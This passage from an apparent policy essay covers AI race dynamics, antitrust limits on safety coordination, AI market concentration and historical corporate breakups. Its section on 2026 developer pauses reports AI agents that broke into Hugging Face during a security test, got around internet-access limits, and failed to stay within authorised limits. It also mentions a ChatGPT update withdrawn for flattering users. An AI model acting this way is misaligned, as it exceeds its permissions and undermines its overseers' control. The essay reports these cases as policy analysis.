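| Four or five racing developers | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers under one common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the assumptions of 18 months and 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the value of *κ* to make three developers race at that speed. When he started from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule lowered it to 4 percent. Comparing the rows is more informative than any single number, but it doesn't show what a breakup would do, because each new developer in the model brings its own computers, whereas the halves of a split company would have to share the existing ones.

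Gan also found a way for developers to remain separate without racing. If each one published every discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule. But in practice, developers publish late and keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read whatever they publish.

### Rivals that can watch and respond

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once. Real companies can watch their competitors and adjust, which may help them slow down together.

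Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. The danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, both keep to a safer pace without a government order, because a catastrophe would end their profits. In between, either outcome can last. Holding back is harder when the firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because one could build a lead before the other noticed.

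Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), shows that trust matters too. If each firm suspects strongly enough that the other might never stop, whatever the danger, both race until disaster strikes. If the suspicion is weaker, they might both stop or both race. Being able to see a competitor stop usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

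These results need not contradict Armstrong's finding that information does harm, because the two models deal with different kinds of information. A developer has reason to hurry if it knows a competitor is close behind, but reason to stop if it knows the competitor has stopped.

There is a little experimental evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player could take a safe step or an unsafe one that was 50 percent longer and paid more, but could lead to a setback later. The researchers had predicted that players would behave more safely when the maximum risk of a setback was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no difference. In comparisons they hadn't planned in advance, people chose the unsafe step more often after their opponent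 had done so, and tended to choose it when they were behind. These findings need repeating. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risks, and every race had two players, so the experiment can't show whether a third player would have made things worse.

Competition doesn't ruin safety in every industry. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the example of pharmaceuticals, where being first is very valuable but regulators, courts and customers punish companies that sell dangerous drugs. For AI, this kind of punishment works best against harms that happen often enough for someone to sue, and a court can't penalise a company after a catastrophe that destroys them both.

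### What developers did under pressure in 2026

The race models predict that a company level with its competitors will cut corners, and Anthropic's rules on pausing changed in that direction. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards it needs before it trains or releases more capable models. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the policy's promise to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

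Later that year, though, developers did pause without waiting for one another. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, after one of its agents got around limits on internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

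These pauses are evidence against the bleakest models of AI competition, in which nobody ever slows down first. But they followed embarrassing failures, and the August pauses lasted only weeks. OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to release a model that might break into a customer's network. Waiting a year to release a model that seems to work, while competitors sell theirs, would cost far more.

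### The proposal to slow down together

Two heads of AI companies have said they would prefer a slower race. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, opens with this exchange.

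Amodei returned to the subject in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

- independent evaluators who work inside AI companies
- coordination among companies on the pace of development
- cooperation between countries

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI promised to match it. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk voiced support for slowing down, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for doing so.

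Evaluators inside the companies could help with the problem of hidden capabilities. But to reassure competitors, they would have to disclose something about unreleased models, and companies could use that sort of information to avoid competing.

It is uncertain how much one company can reduce the danger by slowing down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect that if a company can credibly commit to caution, its competitors will slow down too. In Gan's main scenario, they do so only partly. When one of three developers slows to the pace that a rule for all three would set, the other two cut research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement that the rule would bring.

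Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, in which they accepted internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't cover the pace of development. Gan's model suggests that such audits could reduce risk by increasing work on safety, but that companies would offset part of that reduction by racing faster.

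### Safety agreement or cartel?

When competitors agree to sell less or delay better products, competition lawyers usually call it a cartel. In a lawsuit reported on 21 September 2026, plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of doing this by coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming people who pay for subscriptions, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

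To win, the plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements between companies, not decisions that each makes alone. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege more than similar behaviour by competitors. It must include facts suggesting that they agreed. OpenAI can point to its own security failures as the reason for its pauses. Public support for a slower pace is also weak evidence of a secret deal, particularly when companies express it by asking the government to act, which competitors may lawfully do together.

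If the companies did make an agreement, its legality would depend on what they agreed to do.

Developers can test one another's models, share accident reports or write common safety standards. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Courts normally judge such arrangements under the rule of reason, weighing any harm to competition against the benefits. A federal law on cooperative research guarantees this treatment to qualifying joint ventures and standards work. The main danger is that engineers who meet to discuss a test will also discuss prices or release dates.

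Developers could also agree to pause when a model reaches some dangerous capability, or to limit the computing power they use for research. Such agreements are much riskier legally, because customers would get better models later than under competition. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled the case.

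Developers who agreed on a slower pace for safety reasons might still break antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous and said that this argument belonged in Congress. Developers would have to make almost the same argument to defend their agreement.

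Rival AI developers also have less official guidance on working together than they once did. The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in 2024. That year, Anthropic asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the mere possibility of a lawsuit may discourage useful cooperation. It calls for new guidance and laws to protect responsible joint work on safety without abandoning the core principles of competition law.

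Others distrust the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They favour structured safety talks as a stopgap until Washington provides real leadership. Critics of government intervention also worry that rules on pace might mainly protect the profits of today's leaders, because a start-up that hoped to overtake them would have to slow down as well.

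Gan's model shows why the two sides can disagree about the same agreement. He defines the common rule as the pace that maximises the developers' combined payoff, which a cartel would also try to maximise. In his model that pace is also far safer than racing, because developers who survive have more to gain. But the model contains no prices, so it can't show whether customers would be better off. Gan would separate rules on research and safety from agreements on prices or output, and he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

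Congress could avoid much of the antitrust problem by setting the pace of AI development itself. Companies that obey a law aren't conspiring, and a law could bind those that would never join a voluntary agreement. Congress could also let developers coordinate on research limits while still banning price fixing, which would preserve more of their rivalry than a general exemption from antitrust law.

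### One project instead of several

If racing is the main danger, the most direct remedy is to have a single developer. OpenAI committed to a version of this in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building human-level AI first. More ambitious proposals would merge the leading American or Western developers into one project, probably under government control.

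In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compared having a single Western project with keeping several. They considered three main effects.

A merger would end the race between Western developers, but it might not slow the race with China. Pooling all the computers could speed up the merged project, while government procedures could slow it down. China might respond with a larger effort of its own.

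A single project would have fewer copies of its models to protect and could get more help with security from the government. But it would also be a more tempting target, and might provoke bigger attacks sooner. A government could also help several companies improve their security without merging them.

Hadshar and Davidson found it hard to predict how merging Western AI projects into one would affect racing and security, but they thought it would clearly concentrate power. No other Western project could compete with the central one or expose its mistakes, and everyone else might have less access to advanced AI. Whoever controlled the project would have the decisive power that splitting AI development is supposed to keep anyone from having.

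The danger of provoking another country is serious. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that racing China could lead to a Chinese victory, a war or a loss of human control over AI. They don't think China is set on racing to superintelligence yet, so an American crash programme could help push it into the race.

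Polborn's model gives another reason for doubt. If all the American developers merged and all the Chinese developers did the same, two competitors would remain, which is the worst number in his model when catastrophe matters more than winning. A merger would bring the full benefit of a single developer only if it included every country capable of building such systems, or if the two remaining projects could verify that each had slowed down.

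A government could instead start its own project without closing the others. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that a public project that put safety before speed could improve the overall outcome and encourage private developers to be more careful. UChicago News compares this with a project Switzerland is now pursuing. The private companies would still be independent of the government and of each other, though a slow public project would influence them less if they were far ahead of it.

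## Whether separated AI companies would stay separate

Governments could merge AI developers deliberately, but the industry might also consolidate through market forces alone. If one company can do the work more cheaply than two, or if a small lead grows by itself, then a few years after a court splits a developer, one half may have bought the other or driven it out of business. The economics of AI models and the history of companies that governments have split before give some idea of how likely this is.

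### When one company is cheaper than two

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more firms could. If *C*(*q*) is the cost of producing a quantity *q*, one firm is cheaper than two when

*C*(*q*₁ + *q*₂) < *C*(*q*₁) + *C*(*q*₂)

however the two would divide the market's output into *q*₁ and *q*₂.

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion, and running it costs another $1 billion for every 100 million customers. One company can serve 200 million customers for $3 billion. Two companies with 100 million customers each spend $4 billion between them, a third more, because both have to train a model. If the market grows to 2 billion customers, one company would spend $21 billion and two would spend $22 billion, less than 5 percent more.

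Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, illustrate how such markets collapse with an imaginary factory that could make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If a competitor builds a second factory, the two companies cut prices until the price of a ball covers only the cost of making it, and neither earns back what it spent on its factory. Two companies selling nearly identical AI models could end up in the same position. They would have a strong reason to merge, and if a regulator blocked the merger, one might close anyway.

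### Why AI might be a natural monopoly

Vipra and Korinek suspect that the market for the most capable models is a natural monopoly. Training these models is expensive, but answering each additional question costs little. One company can also make several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies could make one each. Newcomers have to compete for scarce researchers, data and computing power. Vipra and Korinek expected much more competition among models behind the frontier.

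Most newcomers can't afford to compete. Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption* points out that students could start Facebook in a college dormitory, but training a frontier model takes hundreds of millions, if not billions, of dollars' worth of computers and power.

The feedback loop between users and training data that Narechania and Sitaraman describe could add to the leader's advantage. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi see such loops as one reason why a few companies dominate older digital markets. Google still dominates internet search, despite the billions Microsoft has spent on its rival search engine, Bing. By comparison, half of the companies that list on American stock exchanges in a given year are gone about ten and a half years later.

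### Goldstein and Salib's answer

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, accept that training is expensive but argue that the market could easily pay for two companies that each train their own model. They estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion and that running ChatGPT for its users costs around $5 billion. On these figures, a second company that trained its own model and shared the customers would raise the industry's costs from $6 billion to $7 billion. OpenAI expected to take in more than $13 billion in 2025.

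They also point out that if demand for ping-pong balls exceeds what one factory can make, a second company may be able to build the next factory just as cheaply. This argument works less well for AI, because a developer that runs out of capacity can copy its model onto more machines, whereas a newcomer has to train a model first.

The $1 billion figure may also be too low, because a developer must keep paying for research to stay at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib attribute frontier developers' losses largely to research and growth. Investors expect OpenAI and Anthropic to spend a combined $1.3 trillion on data centres, chips and computing power through 2030, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropic's IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026). Some of that will pay for serving customers, a cost that depends on the number of customers, however many companies serve them. But if most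 of it goes on research, duplicating that research at a second company costs much more than Goldstein and Salib's figures suggest.

Goldstein and Salib argue mainly that a company can "fast-follow", matching the leader's model some months later at a fraction of the cost. Better training methods keep making a given level of ability cheaper to reach. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the cost halves about every eight months. Goldstein and Salib compare this with a world in which the price of laying railway track halved every eight months, so that a second railway could open a few years after the first and charge much less.

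Ability also rises slowly with computing power, so a developer that spends far less than the leader may end up only slightly behind. Goldstein and Salib cite a 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in which a model's prediction error was inversely proportional to roughly the 0.05 power of the computing used to train it. By this rule, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing would have an error about 12 percent higher, since 10^0.05 is about 1.12. Even that difference might determine whether a model can finish a difficult job.

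Goldstein and Salib's best-known example is V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in late 2024. V3 far outperformed GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek reported training V3 for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure excludes the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 also excludes research, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's result for about $5 million.

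The example is better evidence about long delays than short ones, because GPT-4 was about 21 months old when V3 appeared. If costs halve every eight months, waiting 21 months cuts a $100 million bill to about $16 million, but waiting six months only cuts it to about $59 million. A company that wants to stay six months behind at a small fraction of the cost therefore can't rely on better methods alone. It can accept a slightly weaker model, or train its model on the leader's answers, which developers call distillation. Vipra and Korinek mention an early example, Alpaca, whose makers trained it on the outputs of a closed model. Distillation only works while the leader lets outsiders use its best model.

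**Learning by doing.** Goldstein and Salib doubt that user data still gives the leader much of an advantage. Until late 2024, developers improved their models mainly by training them on more human writing. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a difficult problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The scarce resource is good problems whose answers a computer can check, and engineers can build these without users. Too much training on what users like can even do harm. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

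User data could become important again for training models to do jobs that a computer can't easily simulate. Goldstein and Salib imagine a model learning electrical work by watching through a camera and directing a human electrician. They note that the developer might have to pay the electrician, so having many ordinary customers wouldn't necessarily help.

**Rewards for inventing.** Customers may also pay for two models with different strengths, such as one that is better at mathematics and another that is better at programming. A leader that can charge high prices for a few months has a reason to invent something new. Goldstein and Salib draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to keep them working but not so much that they can't profit from success. Goldstein and Salib think today's market, with about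 four frontier companies and many followers, may be close to that point. Even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, they would want the government to do nothing about it for now.

The pieces of a broken-up AI company will tend to merge again if Goldstein and Salib are wrong. If they are right, the pieces could survive, but customers would have less need for the breakup. There would still be political reasons for it. In one future that Goldstein and Salib describe, four AI companies earn profits of only 1 percent but take in $10 trillion each a year, and they are immensely powerful without having any market power.

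### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the typical leader held it for about seven weeks.

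This fits Goldstein and Salib's account better than it fits a natural monopoly, but the count tracks models rather than companies, so it also rises when a company's new model overtakes another of its own. Seventeen changes among four companies could mean a close race, or that one company released most of the improvements.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a better test of fast-following because they are often free and many companies can run them. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and 7 points. The lag varies with the task. It was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight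 models*.

The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones that developers can't prepare for, and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that estimate, an apparent lag of four months would be seven or eight.

In a September 2026 survey of 200 companies cited by Bloomberg Opinion, cheaper open-weight models handled more than a third of the text that businesses processed with AI, up from 23 percent a year earlier. This competition limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, even when only a few companies compete at the frontier. It offers less protection against a frontier model that can break into networks or design weapons, because such a model can do a lot of damage before anyone else has one good enough to defend against it.

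Concentration could also move to another stage of the supply chain. Cloud companies earn money whichever model their customers use, so strong competition between model developers might leave cloud companies with most of the power. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, expects developers to respond to falling prices by moving into applications. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), he warns that they could use these applications to lock customers in.

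### How a leader could pull away

All these measurements come from a period when people still directed most AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk on Planned Obsolescence, argues that a lead of a few months could become far more valuable once AI systems greatly speed up AI development.

Suppose two companies are three months apart, and their systems double in capability every year. The leader's system is then about 19 percent more capable (2^0.25 ≈ 1.19). Now suppose the leader's AI takes over the research, and its systems start to double in capability every month. Three months later, the follower has reached the level the leader was at when it began to speed up. The leader is now eight times as capable as the follower, although the follower is still three months behind.

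If the follower speeds up in the same way, the gap stays at eight until the leader's progress slows, and then the follower catches up. The leader gets three months in which nobody can match its system. Whether that is dangerous depends on what it can do in that time. It might make its lead permanent by using its AI to develop weapons that could threaten even the US military (Cotra's example) or to make enough money to buy most of the available chips. It could also do so by keeping its best model to itself, which would stop followers from training on the model's answers.

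Cotra thinks a runaway lead is plausible but not certain, because much depends on how quickly AI research speeds up. Diminishing returns, a shortage of chips, or experiments that take a fixed amount of time could hold the leader back even if its AI had better ideas than any human researcher.

She considers keeping several companies at the same level, but a tight race leaves less time for safety, and keeping them level would be hard anyway. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law rather than the company. The first rule would also help companies that are behind, since they could buy and study whatever the leader was using. Both rules would need outside inspectors.

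Epoch AI's figures show no clear sign of a runaway leader yet. Open models may have gone from three months behind to four, but a one-month difference could come from the choice of dates and models. An index of released models would also miss the most worrying case, where a company pulls far ahead with a system it hasn't released.

### What a crash would do

A company can also disappear because it runs out of money. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026) reports that American technology shares lost more than $4 trillion in one week of November 2026, and that a fund tracking chip companies fell to 42 percent below its summer peak.

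The railways show how this can happen. Many went bankrupt after a financial panic in 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's track, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, thinks an AI crash could be worse for competition. Railway track and telephone cable lasted for decades, so whoever bought a bankrupt network could keep using it. He puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years. A newcomer that bought them cheaply after a crash would soon be using outdated machines to compete with Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

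Cloud companies usually spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts, so Kshirsagar may be too pessimistic about old chips. And unlike chips, models don't wear out. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can still run it after its developer goes bankrupt, and Kshirsagar thinks newcomers could build on such models after a crash. But the models would go out of date if nobody could afford to train new ones.

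A breakup shortly before a crash would be especially fragile. Each successor would have less cash than the old company, and a court would find it hard to block Google from rescuing one if the alternative was bankruptcy. American merger law makes some allowance for failing companies.

### Standard Oil

In May 1911, the Supreme Court upheld an order dissolving Standard Oil of New Jersey, the company through which John D. Rockefeller and his partners controlled most American oil refining. Standard Oil had to hand its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders, which left 34 separate companies.

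The shareholders received a proportional share of every company. Rockefeller had owned about a quarter of the old parent, so he now owned about a quarter of each successor. The order forbade the companies to recombine, but many of them served different regions or did different work, such as refining or running pipelines, and they had little reason to compete at first. They competed more as the original owners sold their shares and the companies expanded into one another's regions.

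A court let two of Standard Oil's successors, Standard Oil of New York and Vacuum Oil, merge in 1931. The merged company later became Mobil, while Standard Oil of New Jersey became Exxon. Exxon and Mobil, the two largest successors, merged in 1999 after 88 years apart. The FTC allowed the merger on condition that they sold more than 2,400 petrol stations. By then, BP had bought the successors in Ohio and Indiana.

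The breakup of Standard Oil had no obvious effect on prices. The company's share of refining had already fallen from about 90 percent to less than two thirds before the ruling, because new oil fields had brought in new competitors. Shares in the successor companies rose sharply after the breakup, which made Rockefeller even richer. Investors evidently didn't expect a price war, though growing demand for petrol also pushed the shares up.

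The breakup of Standard Oil did change who made decisions. In *The Prize* (1991), the historian Daniel Yergin tells how William Burton, a chemist at Standard Oil of Indiana, found a way to get much more petrol from each barrel of crude. Headquarters in New York thought his process was too dangerous and refused to pay for it. After the breakup, the Indiana company's own board approved it, and Burton's stills were running by 1913.

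### The Bell System

Until 1984, AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, provided most American telephone service and made most of the equipment for it. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974. Under a 1982 settlement, AT&T kept its long-distance business, factories and research laboratories, but transferred local telephone service to seven new regional companies on 1 January 1984.

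Each regional company had its own territory. The settlement also barred them from making equipment or selling long-distance service between regions, and federal judge Harold Greene supervised the restrictions for more than a decade.

Congress replaced the settlement with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which aimed to let local, long-distance and cable companies compete in one another's markets, but many merged instead. In 1997, the regional company Southwestern Bell bought its West Coast counterpart, Pacific Telesis. It bought the Midwestern company in 1999, AT&T itself in 2005, and the southern company in 2006, and it took the AT&T name. Two of the other regional companies became part of Verizon. By the end of 2006, only three of the eight companies created by the settlement were still independent of one another. Wheeler writes in the Brookings essay that "scale won." Kshirsagar adds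 that the collapse of telephone and internet companies after 2000 sped up the consolidation.

AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent in 1996, partly because the regional companies didn't want to buy equipment from a competitor. The business never rejoined AT&T and now belongs to the Finnish company Nokia.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer, 2022) found that American inventors' telecommunications patents rose by about 19 percent after the breakup, and that companies unrelated to the Bell System accounted for the increase. Before 1984, the local companies had bought most of their equipment from AT&T's own factories, so an outside inventor had few potential customers. Afterwards, there were seven large buyers with no factories of their own. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, since companies sometimes patent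 trivial ideas and keep important ones secret, but the pattern suggests that AT&T had been keeping other companies out of the market.

### The Japanese zaibatsu and IG Farben

The zaibatsu were family-controlled groups of banks, factories and trading companies. The four largest, Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda, controlled about a quarter of the capital of Japanese companies at the end of the Second World War. The American-led Occupation closed their holding companies, took the families' shares and sold them to the public. It split the trading companies of Mitsui and Mitsubishi into more than a hundred pieces each, and limited how many former colleagues could work for the same new firm. Under a 1947 law, it also listed 325 other large companies for possible breakup. It split only 11 of these, because the United States had come to want an economically strong Japan as a Cold War ally.

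Japan's separated companies began to recombine soon after the Occupation ended in 1952. Mitsubishi's trading company reunited in 1954 and Mitsui's in 1959. The country's largest steelmaker, split in two in 1950, merged again in 1970. The Occupation had left the big banks intact, and they helped rebuild the groups by lending to their former partners and buying stakes in them. But the families that had owned the groups never regained control. Eleanor Hadley, an economist who had worked on the breakups, argued in *Antitrust in Japan* (1970) that the new groups were much looser than the old ones. The economic effect of the breakups is hard to separate from that of land reform, new labour laws and rebuilding after the war.

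One pair did stay separate. In 1949 the Occupation split Dai Nippon, a brewer with about 70 percent of Japan's beer market, into the companies now called Asahi and Sapporo, which still compete.

IG Farben was a German chemical company that became essential to the Nazi war effort and used slave labour at Auschwitz. The Allies seized it in 1945 and, by 1952, had divided its West German plants among three large companies, BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, and several small ones. As with Standard Oil, the old shareholders received shares in the successors. Allied restrictions kept the companies apart at first, and West Germany's own competition law took effect in 1958. The three large companies never merged with one another, though Hoechst took over one of the small successors. BASF and Bayer are still independent, and Hoechst merged with a French company in 1999.

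The breakup of IG Farben, too, seems to have encouraged invention. In *Competition and Innovation* (2022), the economist Felix Poege compared areas of chemistry in which the breakup reduced concentration with areas in which it didn't. Patenting grew strongly in the first group, mainly among German firms that had never belonged to IG Farben. The Allies split the company for military reasons, so they are unlikely to have chosen it because its industry was about to become more inventive.

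### Crandall's doubts and Van Loo's defence

Robert Crandall, an economist at the Brookings Institution, reviewed American monopoly breakups in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (2001). He looked for lower prices and higher output after each breakup and rarely found them. In many cases, including Standard Oil's, the monopoly was already weakening before the court acted. He accepted that the long-distance market became much more competitive after AT&T was split up in 1984, but he credited a rule that made local companies connect their customers to any long-distance company on equal terms, which a regulator could have imposed without the breakup. Competition also lowered long-distance prices in Canada, which had no breakup.

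Rory Van Loo, a law professor at Boston University, argues in *In Defense of Breakups* (2020) that breaking up a company has become much easier than courts recognise. Judges often compare it to unscrambling eggs, but he thinks they rely too much on old failures. He points out that companies now routinely sell or spin off large divisions because investors want them to, with help from bankers and consultants who specialise in this work. Competition authorities also regularly require companies to sell businesses before they may merge.

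The FTC's review of merger cases from 2006 to 2012 partly supports Van Loo. Every sale of a complete, working business preserved competition, but sales of selected assets succeeded only about 70 percent of the time. Half of an AI developer would be more like selected assets than a complete business, since it has probably never operated on its own.

Crandall and Van Loo could both be right, because a breakup can be easy to carry out and still do little for customers. Crandall's case is weakest on invention. An equal-connection rule could open up long-distance service, but it wouldn't have made local companies buy equipment from outsiders, and Watzinger and Schnitzer attribute the extra patents to those purchases. Neither Crandall nor Van Loo asks how long the pieces stayed apart, which matters most to people who want to divide power.

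### Which separations lasted

| Companies | Separated | Rejoined | Years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitsubishi's trading companies | 1947 | 1954 | 7 |
| Southwestern Bell and Pacific Telesis | 1984 | 1997 | 13 |
| Japan's two big steelmakers | 1950 | 1970 | 20 |
| AT&T and Southwestern Bell | 1984 | 2005 | 21 |
| Standard Oil of New Jersey and of New York | 1911 | 1999 | 88 |
| BASF and Bayer | 1952 | Still separate | 74 so far |
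| Asahi and Sapporo | 1949 | Still separate | 77 so far |

The quickest reunions came soon after a government relaxed its rules. Southwestern Bell bought Pacific Telesis the year after Congress replaced the settlement, and Mitsubishi's trading company had reunited two years after the Occupation ended. American electricity companies also fit this pattern. A 1935 law to break up the groups that controlled them limited mergers between distant utilities until Congress repealed it in 2005.

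BASF, Bayer, Asahi and Sapporo had also all been independent before, the German companies until they formed IG Farben in 1925 and the breweries until a merger in 1906. Each therefore had its own plants and an established name when it became independent again. The appeals court in the 2001 Microsoft case was more willing to split companies formed by mergers, so the law may favour the breakups most likely to last. Earlier independence didn't always keep companies apart, though. One of the two Japanese steelmakers had been separate until 1934, but they merged again because both wanted the savings from larger steelworks.

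Shared ownership didn't determine whether broken-up companies stayed separate. Shareholders of Standard Oil and IG Farben initially held a stake in every successor, yet most of the successors stayed apart for decades. In Japan, the Occupation took the owners' shares, but former colleagues and friendly banks put the trading companies back together. Common shareholders may still have softened competition in the early years, as they apparently did among Standard Oil's successors.

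These cases are few, and in each one several possible causes changed at once. But they suggest that a one-off order keeps companies apart less reliably than a rule that stays in force, especially if the separated companies have little identity of their own.

### Companies whose main asset can be copied

If an AI developer were split in two and both halves started with the same model, they would compete more directly than Standard Oil's successors did, because they could sell to the same customers from the first day. But without their own regions, they would also have less to keep them apart. A regional telephone company could survive next to a better-run neighbour because its customers had no other local line, whereas an AI successor could lose its customers within weeks if the other released a clearly better model.

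The copied model would also lose its value quickly, because leading models typically keep their lead for seven weeks. How the developer's chips, researchers and money are divided therefore matters more than who gets its current weights. These resources can't simply be copied as weights can, and one successor could acquire most of the other's without a merger, for example by hiring its best researchers and licensing what they had built.

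In 1956, AT&T settled an earlier case without a breakup by agreeing to license all of its existing patents, nearly 8,000 of them, without charging royalties. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Watzinger, Schnitzer and two colleagues found that other companies built many new inventions on these patents. They found no increase within telecommunications, where AT&T still controlled the customers and bought the equipment it made itself. Forcing an AI developer to release its weights might fail in the same way if the developer still controlled the cloud or the applications that a newcomer would need.

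Thirteen years passed between the Bell breakup and the first big merger. That is too short for anyone who wanted telephone companies to compete permanently, but it could be long enough for AI if the greatest danger comes in the few years when AI systems first take over AI research. A government would have to act before then, and the Bell case took almost ten years from lawsuit to breakup. Brin's plan needs rivals for as long as people depend on AI, and this history gives no reason to expect companies to stay rivals that long without rules that somebody keeps enforcing.

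### What would settle the question

The best evidence would be the gap between the leading company and the second once AI systems do most of the research at both, measured in ability as well as months and including unreleased models. If after two years the second company could still match the leader within a few months, and the leader had been unable to do anything in the meantime that the second couldn't resist, fast-following would have worked under the hardest conditions, and a divided industry would have a good chance of staying divided. If the gap in ability kept growing, or the second company could no longer buy the chips it needed, the runaway-leader argument would be right, and a court order that only divided today's companies would not be enough.

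Public tests can't provide this measurement because they only cover released models. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit independent evaluators, who could provide it if the companies let them compare results.

It is harder to tell whether a court-ordered split would last, because no government has yet split a frontier developer. The closest test would be the forced sale of a cloud company's AI business. Within two or three years of the sale, it should be clear whether the new company was training its own models on chips it had paid for, or relying on its former parent's technology and waiting for permission to be bought back.

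## Rules and rewards that could keep AI developers rivals for decades

Two AI developers can stop competing while remaining separate companies. Each might keep its prices high as long as the other does, or say nothing about dangerous faults in the other's models. They wouldn't have to sign anything or even meet. Economists call this tacit collusion, and a simple model of it shows how strong a rule or reward has to be to make companies compete again.

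### When collusion pays

In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) use a model of *n* equal companies selling the same product to work out which markets favour collusion. While the companies all charge a high price, they share the market's profit equally. If one undercuts the others, it takes the whole profit for one period, but then the others cut their prices too, and no company makes a profit again.

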